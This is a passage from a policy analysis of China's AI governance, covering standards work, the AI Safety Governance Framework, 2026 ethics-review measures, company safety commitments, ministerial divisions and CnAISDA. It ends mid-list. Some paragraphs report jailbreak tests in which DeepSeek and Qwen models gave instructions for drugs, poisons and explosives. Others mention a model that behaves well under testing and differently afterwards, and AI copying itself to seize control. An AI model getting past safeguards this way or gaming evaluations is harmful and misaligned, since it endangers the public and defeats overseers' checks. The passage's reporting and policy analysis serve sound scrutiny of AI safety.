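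Standards also take too long to write. Wei and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an American group that tests AI models, that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, the length would double three to almost seven times while a committee wrote one standard. Wei and colleagues suggest testing a standard in one region, industry or association before proposing it more widely. China already does this. SESEC reports that a Chinese industry standard for embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) was nearly ready for publication when the ITU started work on an international version.

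Some Chinese authors want to go further and spread Chinese standards directly. In *关于人工智能全球治理的分析* ("An Analysis of Global AI Governance"), Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) propose a development fund, based on the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, to encourage Belt and Road countries to adopt Chinese standards for cross-border data. Three of the authors work for China's national science foundation, which published the article in its journal. The bank has about a hundred members besides China, and the article does not explain why they would pay to promote one member's standards. The plan is also in tension with the article's call for countries to write common standards together.

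China is also starting work on new texts at its own events. In July 2026, a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai launched the drafting of global guidelines on embodied AI in industry, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026). If foreign companies and standards bodies join only after the main decisions have been made, they could make the same complaint that Chinese analysts make about the G7.

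### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's best-known domestic text on AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published it in September 2024 and revised it a year later. It lists risks and recommends measures against them, but is not a law or a formal standard. Wei and colleagues present it as the practical companion to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

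Loss of human control over AI is a good risk for comparing the Framework with an international text. The first edition warned, in one sentence at the end of a list of ethical risks, that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. The 2025 revision made preventing loss of control one of its main principles.

The international counterpart is ISO/IEC TS 8200, the specification on controllability that Chinese experts led. It treats control as an engineering problem. Operators need to know what state a system is in, how to take over from it, what the handover will require and what could go wrong during it. Testers need methods for checking all of this.

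The specification is more useful to an engineer, especially for machines such as factory robots or self-driving cars, where an operator can practise taking over. The Framework covers the more serious danger but gives an engineer much less to measure. Neither fully addresses a model that behaves well during tests and differently afterwards, because such a model could hand over control whenever testers asked. Chinese experts led the work on both texts, so the difference between them cannot simply reflect Chinese and Western values. A government framework has to name the dangers that worry leaders, while a standard needs requirements that someone can check.

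GB/T 46347-2025, China's standard on managing AI risks, also draws on the Framework. It scores organisations on how well they plan for, assess, treat, monitor, review and communicate risks. Its list of risk sources includes deepfakes and "information cocoons", in which recommendation systems show people only what they already like. SESEC expects much of the work European companies have done to prepare for the AI Act to count towards the Chinese standard too. The standard is voluntary, but China has often made voluntary standards a condition of selling there in practice, and an official institute has announced trial assessments in software, finance and other industries.

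### Translating *anquan*

The Framework's English title translates *anquan* as "safety", but the committee that wrote it has the same word in its Chinese name and uses "cybersecurity" in its English one. English-language standards distinguish safety from security. In ISO and IEC usage, safety means freedom from intolerable risk, usually of harm to people, property or the environment. Information security means keeping information confidential, accurate and available. Separate committees also handle the two subjects, with SC 42 working on trustworthy AI and its sister committee SC 27 on cybersecurity and privacy.

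A Chinese draft might require a developer to "ensure the *anquan* of the model". If this is translated as "safety", the developer might test whether the model gives dangerous medical advice, whereas "security" might lead them to test whether an attacker can steal or alter it. A Chinese regulator could also have national security in mind and expect checks on political content or foreign access to data, so a company could satisfy one reading and fail the others.

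Official translations have been inconsistent. In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, Huang noticed that the English version of Xi's 2023 initiative used "security" where earlier Chinese statements had used "safety", and thought this might show a move towards more practical policy concerns. The change is weak evidence for that, because the Chinese wording had stayed the same and the Framework's English title went back to "safety" less than a year later.

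The ambiguity of *anquan* can be useful in a diplomatic declaration, because China can support it with sovereignty in mind while Britain supports "safety" with dangerous models in mind. The disagreement resurfaces when someone has to write a test or decide which incidents to report.

Wei and colleagues distinguish the two meanings in their Chinese text by adding a word to *anquan*, so that security becomes roughly "self-protecting *anquan*" and safety becomes "harmless *anquan*", with the English beside each. Standards writers could adopt this widely with almost no effort. However, the two terms do not separate national security from the protection of computer systems, which is the distinction foreign governments are most likely to worry about.

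### UNESCO's Recommendation and China's ethics reviews

Ethics standards raise questions about a government's own conduct, which technical standards can usually avoid. UNESCO's non-binding Recommendation, which China accepted in 2021, calls for governments to introduce assessments of AI's ethical impact and keep people responsible for important decisions. It also opposes using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Huang points out that this provision would have banned some of China's own practices.

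China's most detailed rules on AI ethics are trial measures that ten government bodies issued in early April 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes a full translation. Universities, research institutes, hospitals, companies and other organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up an ethics committee with experts in technology, applications, ethics and law. Those that cannot do so can pay an outside service centre to do the review.

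Before a project starts, its leader sends the committee a plan that covers the algorithms, the sources of data, the likely users, the ethical risks and what to do in an emergency. At least five members must attend a normal review meeting. The committee then has 30 days, or longer for complex cases, to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. It normally checks an approved project at least once a year and can suspend or stop it if the risks change.

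Three kinds of project also need a review by experts whom the authorities choose:

- systems combining people and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk

A large exception lets an activity skip the expert review if it already falls under registration or approval rules, such as those for generative AI services, and those rules include ethical requirements. Many public chatbots could therefore avoid the review. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* describes this as a way to reduce paperwork. It also notes that the measures have no penalties of their own and rely on those in existing laws.

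| Subject | UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Chinese measures (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Central to the whole text | "Respecting life and rights" is one of several general principles |
| Fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy | Included | Included among the points reviewers must check |
| Human control | People keep ultimate responsibility | Reviewers check whether users can guide a system and intervene |
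| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Opposes using AI for them | Does not mention them |
| Means of checking | Governments introduce ethical impact assessments | Committees review projects before they start |

The two texts match well on most practical points, and the Chinese measures go further by setting out for organisations who must do what and by when. The largest difference concerns the power of the state. The measures list public order among the interests that AI might threaten, but not freedom of expression. They also mainly cover research and development, so a police force that bought a finished surveillance system might not need a review.

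The *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a 2025 draft translated by the American research centre CSET, describes ethics reviews as protecting both human life and the social order led by the Communist Party. Critics can reasonably ask whose ethics a committee will apply when it reviews a system that could influence public opinion, since the same review could protect users from manipulation or the government from criticism.

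The Chinese reply is that ethics rules should both meet international good practice and suit national conditions. Geopolitechs reports this as the drafters' stated aim, and China's foreign ministry made a similar argument in a 2022 position paper on AI ethics. National differences are a good reason to let countries organise reviews in their own way, but they do not explain how a government can endorse a text against mass surveillance while continuing the practice.

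It is still uncertain whether the reviews will be thorough. In an official explanation of the measures, China Electronics News acknowledged that companies lack technical methods, complete standards and suitable tools for managing AI ethics. The measures provide for help with all three, including extra support for small firms, and encourage Chinese organisations to work on international ethics standards. In May 2026 the industry ministry started a pilot programme in provinces and cities that already have national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The results should show whether committees ever reject or change a project that their own organisation wants.

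### What companies promised and what they publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance that belongs to CAICT. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the text as very close to the commitments that companies from around the world had made at the Seoul summit in May. At Seoul, companies had promised to publish a framework explaining how they would measure severe risks and when they would hold a model back.

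At the World AI Conference in July 2025, CnAISDA took up the Chinese commitments and slightly expanded their coverage of international cooperation and frontier risks. DeepSeek did not sign this second version. Its absence was striking because it was then China's most famous AI company abroad, but the absence is not clear evidence of the company's reasons.

AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that companies elsewhere had a patchy record too. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published what it promised, so this finding is stronger evidence than a general complaint about a lack of concern for safety. But it covers only the Seoul signatories, not all 17 companies, and some firms may have published more since then.

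The most thorough Chinese testing that AI Frontiers describes came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory rather than a company. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, together with an analysis of Chinese and foreign models. The tests covered dangers that Chinese evaluations had mostly neglected, such as deception by a model and help with weapons of mass destruction. The laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, which suggests that shared methods can spread without formal membership of the institutes' network.

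Companies publish some results. DeepSeek's technical papers include tests of jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. China Media Project reports that, by DeepSeek's figures, jailbreaks worked up to three times as often on its model as on comparable ones from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek deserves some credit for publishing such an unflattering result.

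DeepSeek said an additional risk control system had solved the problem. The China Media Project then tried the model on DeepSeek's website in late 2025, where this system was presumably running, and quickly obtained instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max failed in the same way. The researchers used an old and simple trick that no longer worked on OpenAI's models. They tried only a few requests, so the test cannot show how often the safeguards fail, but it shows that both companies had not fixed a well-known weakness.

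The China Media Project also questions Beijing's motives. It quotes an expert commentary published with the revised Framework, in which one stated purpose is to "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and help Chinese AI expand abroad. This criticism is weaker than the one based on the test results, because companies everywhere use safety standards to win customers, and a commercial motive can lead to real improvements if customers check the claims.

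Open models are harder to defend on safety grounds, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. Ge and colleagues defend them on grounds of fairness, saying that DeepSeek's open models let developing countries build their own AI cheaply and depend less on closed foreign systems. That benefit is real, but it also gives a company reason to test a model especially carefully before releasing it, and to publish the results for the people who will build on it.

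China's new rules add internal checks but make few of them public. Under the 2026 ethics measures, organisations must register their ethics committees and riskiest projects on a national platform and file annual reports there. Government departments share the registration information with each other. The measures do not require companies to publish their reviews or test results, so foreign customers and regulators still depend on what each company chooses to release.

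## Divided responsibilities and missing laws inside China

China has no single AI regulator, so several ministries usually write each AI rule together. For example, ten government bodies jointly issued the 2026 ethics measures. Several ministries also influence what China tells other countries about AI. Some Chinese writers see this division, and the lack of a national AI law, as weaknesses. Others defend the arrangement, arguing that it lets the government react quickly to a changing technology.

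### The division of ministries

| Body | Work on AI at home | Part in dealings abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Has led the rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI; keeps a registry of algorithms | Organises the World Internet Conference |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research policy, early ethics principles | Sent a vice-minister to the Bletchley summit |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial and commercial AI; oversees CAICT | Technical standards, largely through CAICT |
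| Ministry of Public Security | Co-signs rules on algorithms, investigates offences | Police cooperation |
| National Development and Reform Commission (the planning commission) | Economic planning, recently also the AI law | Helps to build WAICO |
| Foreign ministry | No regulatory role | Negotiates at the UN, handles treaties |

The fullest account of how these bodies deal with each other is a foreign one, Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), which traces China's early AI rules back to the scholars and officials who shaped them. The Cyberspace Administration put its concerns to the Party's Central Committee and, after the committee approved the subject, wrote a draft. It borrowed experts from think tanks under other ministries, then brought in other agencies to sign the final text, which gave them a stake in enforcing it. Three bodies signed the 2022 rules on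 deepfakes, and seven signed the 2023 measures on generative AI.

Sheehan also found strong rivalry among ministries, because each wants the leadership to adopt its own policies. He doubted that the Cyberspace Administration would keep its lead, since its main job is to control online content and AI was spreading into cars, finance and research. Later events partly support his view. In the second half of 2026, the planning commission briefed the press on the AI law, and China Central Television listed risk monitoring and the building of WAICO among the commission's tasks. The briefing suggests that the Cyberspace Administration is no longer the only agency at the center of AI policy, though it does not show that the commission can overrule other agencies.

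The Party has authority over all of these bodies. The Cyberspace Administration is both a state agency and the office of a Party commission that Xi heads. In 2023 Sheehan concluded that Xi set the general direction of AI regulation and left the details to others. Xi has since become much more visible in AI diplomacy, through his speech in Shanghai and his talks with Trump.

### How a position reaches an international meeting

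For treaties, a 1990 law sets out the procedure:

1. The foreign ministry, or another ministry in consultation with it, proposes negotiations and prepares a Chinese draft.
2. The State Council examines the draft and decides.
3. A delegation negotiates, and an authorised representative signs.
4. If the agreement is important enough to need ratification, the State Council sends it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body.
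5. The committee votes, and the president ratifies the agreement on the strength of that vote.

The WAICO agreement went from signing to approval by the Standing Committee in under four months. Graylin and colleagues report that Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed it for China on 16 July 2026. On 4 November, the senior lawmakers who manage the committee's agenda heard a report on the agreement and reviewed a draft decision to ratify it, according to Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026). The full committee approved the decision two days later.

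A non-binding text such as the Bletchley Declaration does not go to the legislature, and little is publicly known about who approves it. Presumably the affected ministries have to agree, as do the Party's foreign-policy leaders on sensitive points. Getting their agreement could take longer than a summit host allows, though there is no public evidence that slow approval kept China from backing the ministers' statement in Seoul.

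Different officials represent China in different AI talks. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science, attended the Bletchley summit in 2023. A foreign ministry official led the Chinese side in the 2024 Geneva talks with the United States. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the Paris summit, and another vice premier, He Lifeng, prepared the 2026 agreement on AI incidents. Foreign officials who got to know the science ministry at Bletchley would have needed new contacts for each later negotiation or summit.

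The United States has changed its speakers as often as China has, from Vice President Kamala Harris at Bletchley to the Treasury secretary in 2026. The difference is at the working level, where foreign specialists have had one American government institute to approach about testing models since late 2023, though its name has changed.

### The weaknesses Chinese writers identify

In October 2026, *Procuratorate Daily*, the newspaper of China's prosecutors, bluntly criticized overlapping mandates in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* ("How Can Legislation Help Solve the Problems of AI Governance?"). The article argues that when each department and industry makes rules for its own area, gaps easily open between them. AI risks cross the boundaries between these areas. This is the newspaper's own judgment, which it does not attribute to any of the scholars it interviewed.

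In a July 2026 interview with *Legal Daily*, Dai Xin, vice-dean of Peking University's law school, said an AI law should state clearly who decides each kind of question and by what procedure, which suggests that the present rules leave this unclear. Companies complain about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before they can launch a product, according to scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) ("Zhejiang University Releases Proposed AI Law").

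These complaints are about domestic administration. On the lack of a single counterpart for foreigners, the clearest Chinese text remains the Tsinghua and Alibaba paper of 2024, with its discreet call for a "single window". Foreign analysts have described the problem in far more detail. Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, searched for Chinese institutions that did the same work as the British and American safety institutes. They recommended five, for different purposes:

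- CAICT for evaluations
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research, evaluations and international cooperation
- the standards committee TC260 for standards
- Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance for international cooperation
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute, also for international cooperation

They considered a sixth, Peng Cheng Laboratory, less suitable because of its close links to the Chinese military. A foreign institute would have struggled to learn this without specialists who read Chinese.

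Chinese scholars worry most about the lack of an AI law. China's AI rules are mostly departmental rules, which rank below laws and State Council regulations. Zeng Lin, a lawyer in Hangzhou, told *Procuratorate Daily* that courts can use the 2023 measures on generative AI when they reason about how careful a company should have been, but cannot base a ruling in a copyright dispute directly on them. Zhi Zhenfeng, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the duties to file algorithms, be transparent and assess safety moved into law to give them more authority.

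In the interview, which also appeared in English as China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Dai says a complete and mature legal framework is an important basis for China's international credibility in AI. This is plausible for commitments that depend on companies, because a foreign government has more reason to trust a Chinese promise to report dangerous test results if a published law requires developers to hand over those results.

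Criticism of the limits on companies and associations comes mostly from abroad. Wang, for example, complains in the Jamestown Foundation article that China's proposals give non-governmental groups little role. Chinese associations generally need an official sponsor to register. Since 2017, foreign non-profits wanting to work in China have had to register with the police or operate through an approved Chinese partner. These rules make it hard for China to develop an equivalent of METR, which can criticise developers and governments without permission.

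Still, some private participants are active abroad. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, joined the writing team of the first International AI Safety Report. Singer and colleagues note that two more Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed the Seoul safety commitments at the Paris summit. Companies also influence regulation at home. Sheehan describes how Tencent popularised the neutral-sounding term "deep synthesis", which replaced "deepfakes" in the title of the 2022 rules.

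Graylin reports that central and local governments want shares in AI start-ups, but that firms planning to expand abroad often resist because state ownership may count against them there. Laboratory leaders told him in July 2026 that nobody in government was pressing them to stop releasing open models. Yet Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that month that the authorities were considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models. If Beijing adopts such limits, companies will also have less freedom to share models with foreign testers.

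### CnAISDA

CnAISDA is the closest thing China has to a single counterpart. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its history from interviews and Chinese documents. After Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes in November 2023, a small group of well-connected Chinese experts began to want a Chinese one. Several of them said so publicly at a Beijing conference in June 2024, the same month Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network".

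Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutes that seemed to be competing to become the national AI safety institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. In September 2024 Zeng showed a slide at the UN that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". There was no official announcement until February 2025, when CnAISDA presented itself at a side event of the Paris summit.

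The outcome spared the government from choosing a winner. CnAISDA's members include universities such as Tsinghua, state-backed laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and two research bodies under the industry ministry, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The latter has little record in AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may provide administrative support or represent the interests of industry. The types of member they describe do not include private companies.

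The people behind CnAISDA matter more than its structure. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua, told the Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would be "eliminated" if it did nothing about AI. Xue Lan advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, introduced CnAISDA to foreign readers in the *South China Morning Post*, though she is not on its website.

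CnAISDA represents China abroad and also advises the government. The document it circulated in Paris proposes the UN as the central platform, with safety institutes around the world sharing good practices. It also calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. This goes further than most official Chinese texts of the time and outside the UN framework that China usually prefers.

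CnAISDA lacks nearly everything an institute needs to act alone. Britain's institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA, which used Tsinghua's telephone number and address and had a website only in English. They could not establish which part of the government had backed it, but thought it might be the planning commission.

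The organisation's name also changes to suit its audience. The English name puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name reverses the order. The Chinese name also uses the word for "network" where the English has "association", perhaps to avoid confusion with the international network of safety institutes.

By July 2026 Chinese safety work had grown considerably, though mostly in the member institutions. In the report by Graylin and colleagues, Triolo writes that groups in Shanghai build the testing tools while groups in Beijing define which risks to test for. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's platform, OpenCompass, covers hundreds of benchmarks. Triolo argues that foreigners were wrong to keep asking where China's safety institute was, because the Chinese government had deliberately spread the work out, as it does in semiconductors and biotechnology.

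"Deliberately" is hard to accept in full because rival groups competed for a national role in 2024. The network may have been a compromise that officials later found convenient. Triolo himself points out a serious gap in the Shanghai laboratory's role. It develops its own models and may also evaluate its competitors' models, and he found little public evidence that it can demand access to those models before release or that its findings affect regulators' decisions.

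### Which reforms China has adopted

| Proposal | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A system for supervising AI safety | Adopted by the Party as a goal in July 2024, still under construction |
| AI provisions in the Cybersecurity Law | Adopted in October 2025, in force since January 2026 |
| A comprehensive national AI law | In preparation, not adopted |
| A national AI office | Proposed by scholars, not adopted |

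In July 2024 the Central Committee decided to set up an AI safety supervision system. Ministries had to take the subject seriously because the decision came from the Party's top leadership. However, the decision did not specify which risks the system should cover. The official explanation mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an official in Jiangsu Province called in *People's Daily* for research on frontier safety and controllable models.

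Later texts have added detail slowly. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. On 29 June 2026 the State Council asked for supervision that adapts to change and varies with the level of risk, Xinhua reported. A month later the planning commission again said it would establish and improve monitoring, warning and emergency response. The similar wording after 15 months suggests that much of the work remains.

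The amended Cybersecurity Law put AI into a national law on security for the first time. Its new article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, improving ethics rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. But the article names no agency, gives nobody the power to inspect a model and places no specific duty on developers, so Zhi is generous in calling the amendment a solid legal foundation for trustworthy and controllable AI. It is more useful as a basis for further rules from ministries.

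The comprehensive AI law has taken much longer than people expected. The State Council announced in June 2023 that it would prepare a draft. Within weeks, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published their own version, which specialists debated in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). The scholars' version would have created a national AI office and required permits for AI on a "negative list" of risky uses. Sheehan thought an official draft might appear in late 2023 or 2024, followed by up to 18 months of revision.

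The two plans published on 11 May 2026 still placed a comprehensive AI law at an early stage. The State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation on the "healthy development" of AI. The legislature's plan said that the bodies concerned should research and draft the law, which would be debated later if circumstances allowed. At a briefing on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official of the planning commission, promised faster work on a "basic" and "comprehensive" law, but Caixin's report of the briefing gives no date for a draft.

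Scholars have continued to write drafts in the meantime. The latest, from Zhejiang University in October 2026, is meant to protect users while removing the duplicated procedures that companies complain about. Its late date suggests that scholars still see a chance to influence the official text.

Zhi argues that China should first regulate particular fields, then pass a unified law when it understands how AI develops, how industries use it and how well the existing rules work. A general law written too early might contain little but vague principles. Experts interviewed by *Procuratorate Daily* described the underlying problem as the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to regulate when it is new and its dangers are hard to foresee, and becomes harder to regulate once the dangers are clear.

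Local governments are meanwhile testing their own rules. *AI立法地方探路* ("Local Governments Explore AI Legislation", 2026), from the state news magazine *Liaowang*, presents local AI laws as trials for later national safety regulation. Some places are also creating new offices. In July 2026, Foshan's Shunde district opened a bureau for embodied AI, the first in the country according to *Science and Technology Daily*. The bureau's job is to promote the industry. Graylin notes that superiors judge local leaders on jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability, so Beijing will probably learn more from such experiments about attracting companies than about controlling dangerous models.

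### Obstacle or advantage

China's piecemeal approach has let it regulate AI faster than it likely could have with a comprehensive law. The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, and a much less restrictive final version in July. Sheehan points out that each rule also gave regulators tools they could reuse in the next. For example, they created the algorithm registry for recommendation systems and later used it for deepfakes and chatbots.

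There is limited evidence that quick rules work. The 2022 rules on deepfakes required visible labels on synthetic content that might mislead the public, and since September 2025 providers have also had to put hidden labels in a file's metadata. *Procuratorate Daily* cites a research team at an unnamed university that used the hidden labels to trace a false news story across borders in 12 hours, compared with an earlier average of 72 hours. This is a single case chosen by the people who worked on it, so it is weak support for a national policy.

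In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes lenient regulation as a strategy. In her view, the 2023 measures and the local AI laws offer the public little protection. They mainly signal to companies that the government wants growth, and they help ministries, investors and local officials coordinate. This may give Chinese firms a short-term lead over American and European rivals, but she warns that rules may lag behind the technology until accidents happen.

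Her argument is about industry, and an arrangement that is good for companies can still be bad for diplomacy. She writes that the Chinese state makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little desire to regulate them strictly. A new coordinating office would not change that, so it would help produce an AI law only if the main obstacle is quarrelling between ministries.

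The record since 2023 suggests that divided responsibilities matter less when the leadership has decided what it wants. WAICO went from proposal to Chinese ratification in under a year and a half, even though the foreign ministry, the planning commission, the State Council and the legislature were all involved. CnAISDA launched 15 months after the Bletchley summit, with no staff. The two are not fully comparable, because WAICO is mainly about development, on which Chinese ministries agree, while a safety institute might have had to restrain Chinese companies.

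A country can also lead without a comprehensive AI law. Britain and the United States had none when they started the safety summits and the first safety institutes. Their institutes also relied on voluntary agreements with companies for access to unreleased models, so the Shanghai laboratory's lack of legal powers is less unusual than it looks. The British and American institutes did have government mandates and their own staff, and they did not sell models.

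Without waiting for the AI law, the State Council could name one existing body to receive foreign warnings and arrange joint tests, give it a budget, and separate its evaluators from any laboratory that builds competing models. The leadership would lose some of the flexibility that Singer and colleagues think it values, because choosing one body would settle the competition between institutions that CnAISDA left unresolved.

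## Expertise, staffing and influence in international bodies

Even a well-funded Chinese safety institute would need people who can turn its findings into text that other governments accept. Some Chinese writers argue that good technology should be enough to give a country a say. In *Can't leave China out of AI*, a *China Daily* opinion piece, Li and Li (2024) said China should help set global norms because of its "pivotal role" in advancing AI. Analysts who study discourse power more closely treat technical strength and influence as separate, because a country can build excellent AI while others write the rules.

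China endorsed the G20's AI principles in 2019, but others had already chosen much of the wording. The principles build on the OECD's recommendation, as Cheng Jing and Zeng Jinghan point out in *Shaping AI's Future?*, and China does not belong to the OECD.

### How a proposal gains or loses weight

Research provides the definitions and checkable evidence that a proposal needs. Being early also helps, because once a committee starts from one country's terms, everyone else has to argue for changes. In 2021 Chinese research institutes and companies drafted a national standard for AI terms. According to Cheng and Zeng, the draft acknowledged that the United States had already submitted its own terminology for international use.

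Citing a 2019 Swedish policy brief, Cheng and Zeng write that many Chinese proposals for new technical standards failed at a very early stage because they were of poor quality. They partly blame the state's hurry to catch up, which encouraged experts to submit more proposals instead of better ones.

Language causes trouble even for experienced institutions. *International Rules of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2023), a report from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, describes the aims of a summit in The Hague on responsible military AI. One wrong character in the Chinese edition changes "responsible" to "person in charge", and the English edition then gives one of the summit's aims as raising the importance of "use of artificial intelligence by military leaders". The English edition also calls deepfakes "deep forgery". A foreign official could easily misunderstand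 the first phrase and would probably take the whole report less seriously because of the second.

A proposal also needs supporters, and people to work on it after the meeting ends. In November 2020, Xi told G20 leaders that China wanted the group to hold special meetings on putting its AI principles into practice. Researchers from Chinese think tanks and elsewhere suggested a G20 committee to coordinate AI governance, but none existed when Cheng and Zeng wrote. The G20 has no secretariat, so it depends on its members to carry out its agreements. China had more success at UNESCO, which has permanent staff. Its efforts there led to the Beijing Consensus on AI and Education, the first international guidance on using AI to meet the UN's education goals.

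### The Peking University measurement

Wang Chuhan, Pan Jiali and Li Guangjian (2025) of Peking University tried to measure discourse power in *中国人工智能话语权提升路径研究* ("The Path of Enhancing China's Discourse Power in Artificial Intelligence"), aiming to help China gain influence that matches its national strength. They divided discourse power into three dimensions: academic (influence through research), industrial (through companies and products) and rules (through norms and regulation).

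Each dimension has its own set of variables. To score countries, they combine two ways of weighting the variables with two ways of calculating a total:

- Equal weighting treats every variable as equally important.
- Entropy weighting gives more weight to variables on which countries differ more. If *p* is each country's share of the total for one variable and *n* is the number of countries, the variable's entropy is *E* = −(1/ln *n*) × Σ *p* ln *p*. Its weight is proportional to 1 − *E*.
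- TOPSIS imagines one country with the best value on every variable and another with the worst. A real country's score is its distance from the worst divided by the sum of its distances from the worst and the best, so it runs from 0 to 1.
- Set pair analysis compares a country with a benchmark and records how far the two agree (*a*), differ in an uncertain way (*b*) or are opposed (*c*). These shares add up to 1 and give a score of *a* + *bi* − *c*, where *i* is a number between −1 and 1 that the analyst chooses.

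The choice of weights can matter a great deal. The table applies TOPSIS to three invented countries and two invented variables.

| Country | Papers | Committee posts | Score with equal weights | Score with entropy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| B | 90 | 6 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| C | 100 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The countries publish similar numbers of papers but hold very different numbers of posts, so entropy weighting gives the posts about 94 per cent of the weight. Country C's lead in research then has almost no effect on the result. Wang, Pan and Li were right to compare several methods, because any one of them could have been misleading.

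Some Chinese analysts have found that China has a clear advantage in industrial discourse power but could improve its academic discourse power. They recommend focusing on rules.

Xiao Qian's 2024 article in *Global Times* said China had fewer AI start-ups than the United States, which makes the industrial result look too favourable to China. Both can be right, since China could be behind the United States and still far ahead of most other countries. The academic result is easier to believe if quality counts as well as quantity. At ICLR 2026, for instance, Chinese institutions had a smaller share of the selective oral papers than of the posters.

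Such a score cannot explain why a country has little influence over rules. Weak drafting, a late start and foreign distrust would all lower it, but they need different remedies. A low score also doesn't prove that more effort would increase a country's influence. If China scores badly partly because it is outside the G7, better-trained officials won't change that. A national total also combines the UN, where China is an insider, with the network of safety institutes, where it is not a member.

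### How the diagnosis changed, 2017 to 2023

Chinese scholars were more hopeful in the late 2010s. Cheng and Zeng trace this mood to an older debate about Deng Xiaoping's advice that China keep a low profile and never claim leadership. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics argued that China's passivity forced it to accept rules made by the West. Under Xi, "striving for achievement" became the guiding idea.

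AI seemed to offer China an opening because nobody had yet built the institutions to govern it, whereas the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had been running for decades. In 2017, Gao Qiqi wrote of China's "special mission" in the age of AI, which included helping developing countries. In 2018, Chen Weiguang and Yuan Jing put sovereign states at the top of the "AI governance pyramid". In 2019, Gong Chen was among those who wanted China to provide public goods for AI governance. These scholars mostly discussed what China should contribute and gave less thought to whether other countries would accept it.

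By late 2021 Cheng and Zeng were much less optimistic. The new field was less open than it had looked, because most AI initiatives grew inside existing bodies, many with a mainly Western membership. The OECD had become especially influential. Partly to counter China, the United States had also helped create or had joined newer groups, such as the Global Partnership on AI and a defence partnership with its allies.

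In October 2023, Lu and colleagues accused the United States, Britain and the Netherlands of trying to monopolise the rules. They suspected that Britain's upcoming AI safety summit was meant to secure joint British and American leadership. Weeks later, China attended the summit at Bletchley and signed its declaration, so the meeting was more open than they had feared. They also thought developing countries lacked the technology, motivation and awareness to take part in rule-making.

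Several of these obstacles have since become smaller.

| Obstacle in the earlier assessments | Named by | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor-quality standards proposals | Cheng and Zeng | Probably smaller: Chinese experts have led six published documents in SC 42 |
| Few useful platforms apart from the G20 | Cheng and Zeng | Smaller: China has sponsored a UN resolution and signed at two AI summits |
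| Developing countries not taking part | Lu and colleagues | Smaller at the UN: more than 140 countries co-sponsored China's resolution |
| Need for a dialogue with Washington on AI stability | Lu and colleagues | Partly met: the two governments agreed on one in 2026 |
| Exclusion from the G7 and the OECD | Cheng and Zeng | Little change |

The evidence on standards is the most concrete. When Cheng and Zeng wrote, SC 42 had only approved a Chinese-proposed project on knowledge engineering, which has since become a full international standard.

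### The 2024 warning of marginalisation

In March 2024 a local official warned that the rise of generative AI threatened to marginalise China in international governance. The official submitted a proposal on the subject at the Two Sessions, the annual meetings of China's legislature and its main political advisory body. Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, described it at an event in Washington, according to The Washington Times (2024). It had three stages:

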